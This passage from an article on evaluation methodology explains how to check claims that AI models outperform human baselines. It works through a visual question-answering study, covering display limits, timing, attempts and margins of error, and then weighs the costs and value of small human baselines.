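7. How many attempts did each side get, and how did the researchers combine the scores?
8. Is the lead larger than the uncertainty over people and items?

For each gap, including missing information, the reader should note which side it favours and, if possible, by how many points. If the AI system wins even though most of the gaps favour people, the claim is probably sound. If the gaps favour the AI, the reader should check whether their combined effect could be as large as its lead.

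When a paper reports a "human baseline", it is easy to forget to check whether the participants had help from AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants in the human baseline could use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so their score doesn't show what people can do without AI.

### Applying the check to HumanVQA

Besides reviewing other reports, Kang and colleagues tested people and 20 AI models on 960 questions about images. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they averaged 66.9 percent, and 13 models scored higher. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they averaged 81.0 percent, and only six models scored higher. A headline writer might summarize the second result as "six AI models understand images better than humans". Kang and colleagues don't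 make this claim, but readers often meet ones like it.

| Question | What the study did | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Compared models with the average online participant | Neither, if the headline makes this clear |
| 2. People | 100 people, all of whom passed at least six of eight attention checks | People, slightly |
| 3. Tasks | Same questions for both, cut to two answer options | Models, slightly |
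| 4. Time | No limit per image, but 240 questions in a timed session | Models, by an unknown amount |
| 5. Display | Images up to 6.7 inches wide, with no zoom | Models, probably by several points |
| 6. Effort | Attention checks, which don't detect half-hearted work | Models, if people hurried |
| 7. Attempts | One answer per person, and models averaged over up to five prompts | People |
| 8. Uncertainty | About 60 answers per person in this condition | Unclear for small leads |

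Cutting the questions to two options has little effect on the comparison between people and models. On 192 questions that people also answered with all the original options, the extra options lowered human scores by 16 to 21 points and model scores by 18 to 26.

The display matters much more. On V*, a set of questions about small details in large images, people with unlimited viewing time got only 60.6 percent right, when guessing would give 50. The published human score on V* is 98.95 percent. V* makes up a tenth of the questions, so using the published score instead would raise the overall human score from 81.0 to about 84.8. This estimate is rough because the two V* scores come from different sets of questions and different formats, but the original format had more answer options, which should have made it harder.

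Making the images larger within the study changed accuracy by only 2.7 points, more likely because some details were too small to see at any of the sizes than because the display was good enough. For the eleven strongest models of one type, V* and two other benchmarks supplied 76 percent of the questions that a model got right and most people got wrong, but only 30 percent of all questions.

The eighth question leads to a smaller correction. If people's true abilities had a standard deviation of about 5 points, the human average would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. A model that scores one point above the human average could therefore be level with people or slightly behind.

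The evidence supports only a narrow form of the claim, that some of these models answer more of the questions correctly than a typical online participant who looks at a small image and can't zoom in. It doesn't support the headline, because any model that leads by less than about four points could fall behind people with a better view. The 13-model version fails at the fourth question, unless the claim is about what people take in at a glance.

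### When a small baseline is worth having

Large baselines are often too expensive for long tasks. A human run in *TasteVal* cost $9,123 on average, so testing 50 experts on a single task at that rate would cost about $456,000. Requiring 50 people for every baseline would mostly result in benchmarks with no baseline.

A few people are enough to show that a task is possible, reveal that the instructions make no sense, or confirm a very large difference between a model and people. If a baseline of five people has a margin of error of about 10 points, a model that leads by 40 is almost certainly ahead of the average person in the population they were drawn from, provided they were a fair sample and had suitable conditions. A lead of 5 points would be within the margin of error, so the same baseline couldn't confirm it.

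Researchers with a small budget should usually recruit more people and give each fewer items. In the example where five people each answered 200 items, the margin was 9.5 points. If twenty people each answer a random 50 of those items, the total is still 1,000 answers, but the margin is only about 5.7 points. Recruiting more people works less well when each person needs hours to learn the task.

If even a small baseline is impossible, for example because the test involves restricted information, under STREAM's rules evaluators should explain why and give readers something else to compare the score with, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts or the score of a more capable model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models can hide a gradual rise in dangerous abilities, because each new model looks unremarkable next to the last.

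A small baseline is worse than none when people cite its score without describing how it was measured. "Humans score 58 percent" sounds like a fact about people in general, an impression avoided by writing "two people per task averaged 58 percent, and they often differed by 20 points." Publishing every person's answers, as Declerck and colleagues recommend, also helps because other researchers can then recalculate the score differently, or test ten more people under the same conditions and combine the results.
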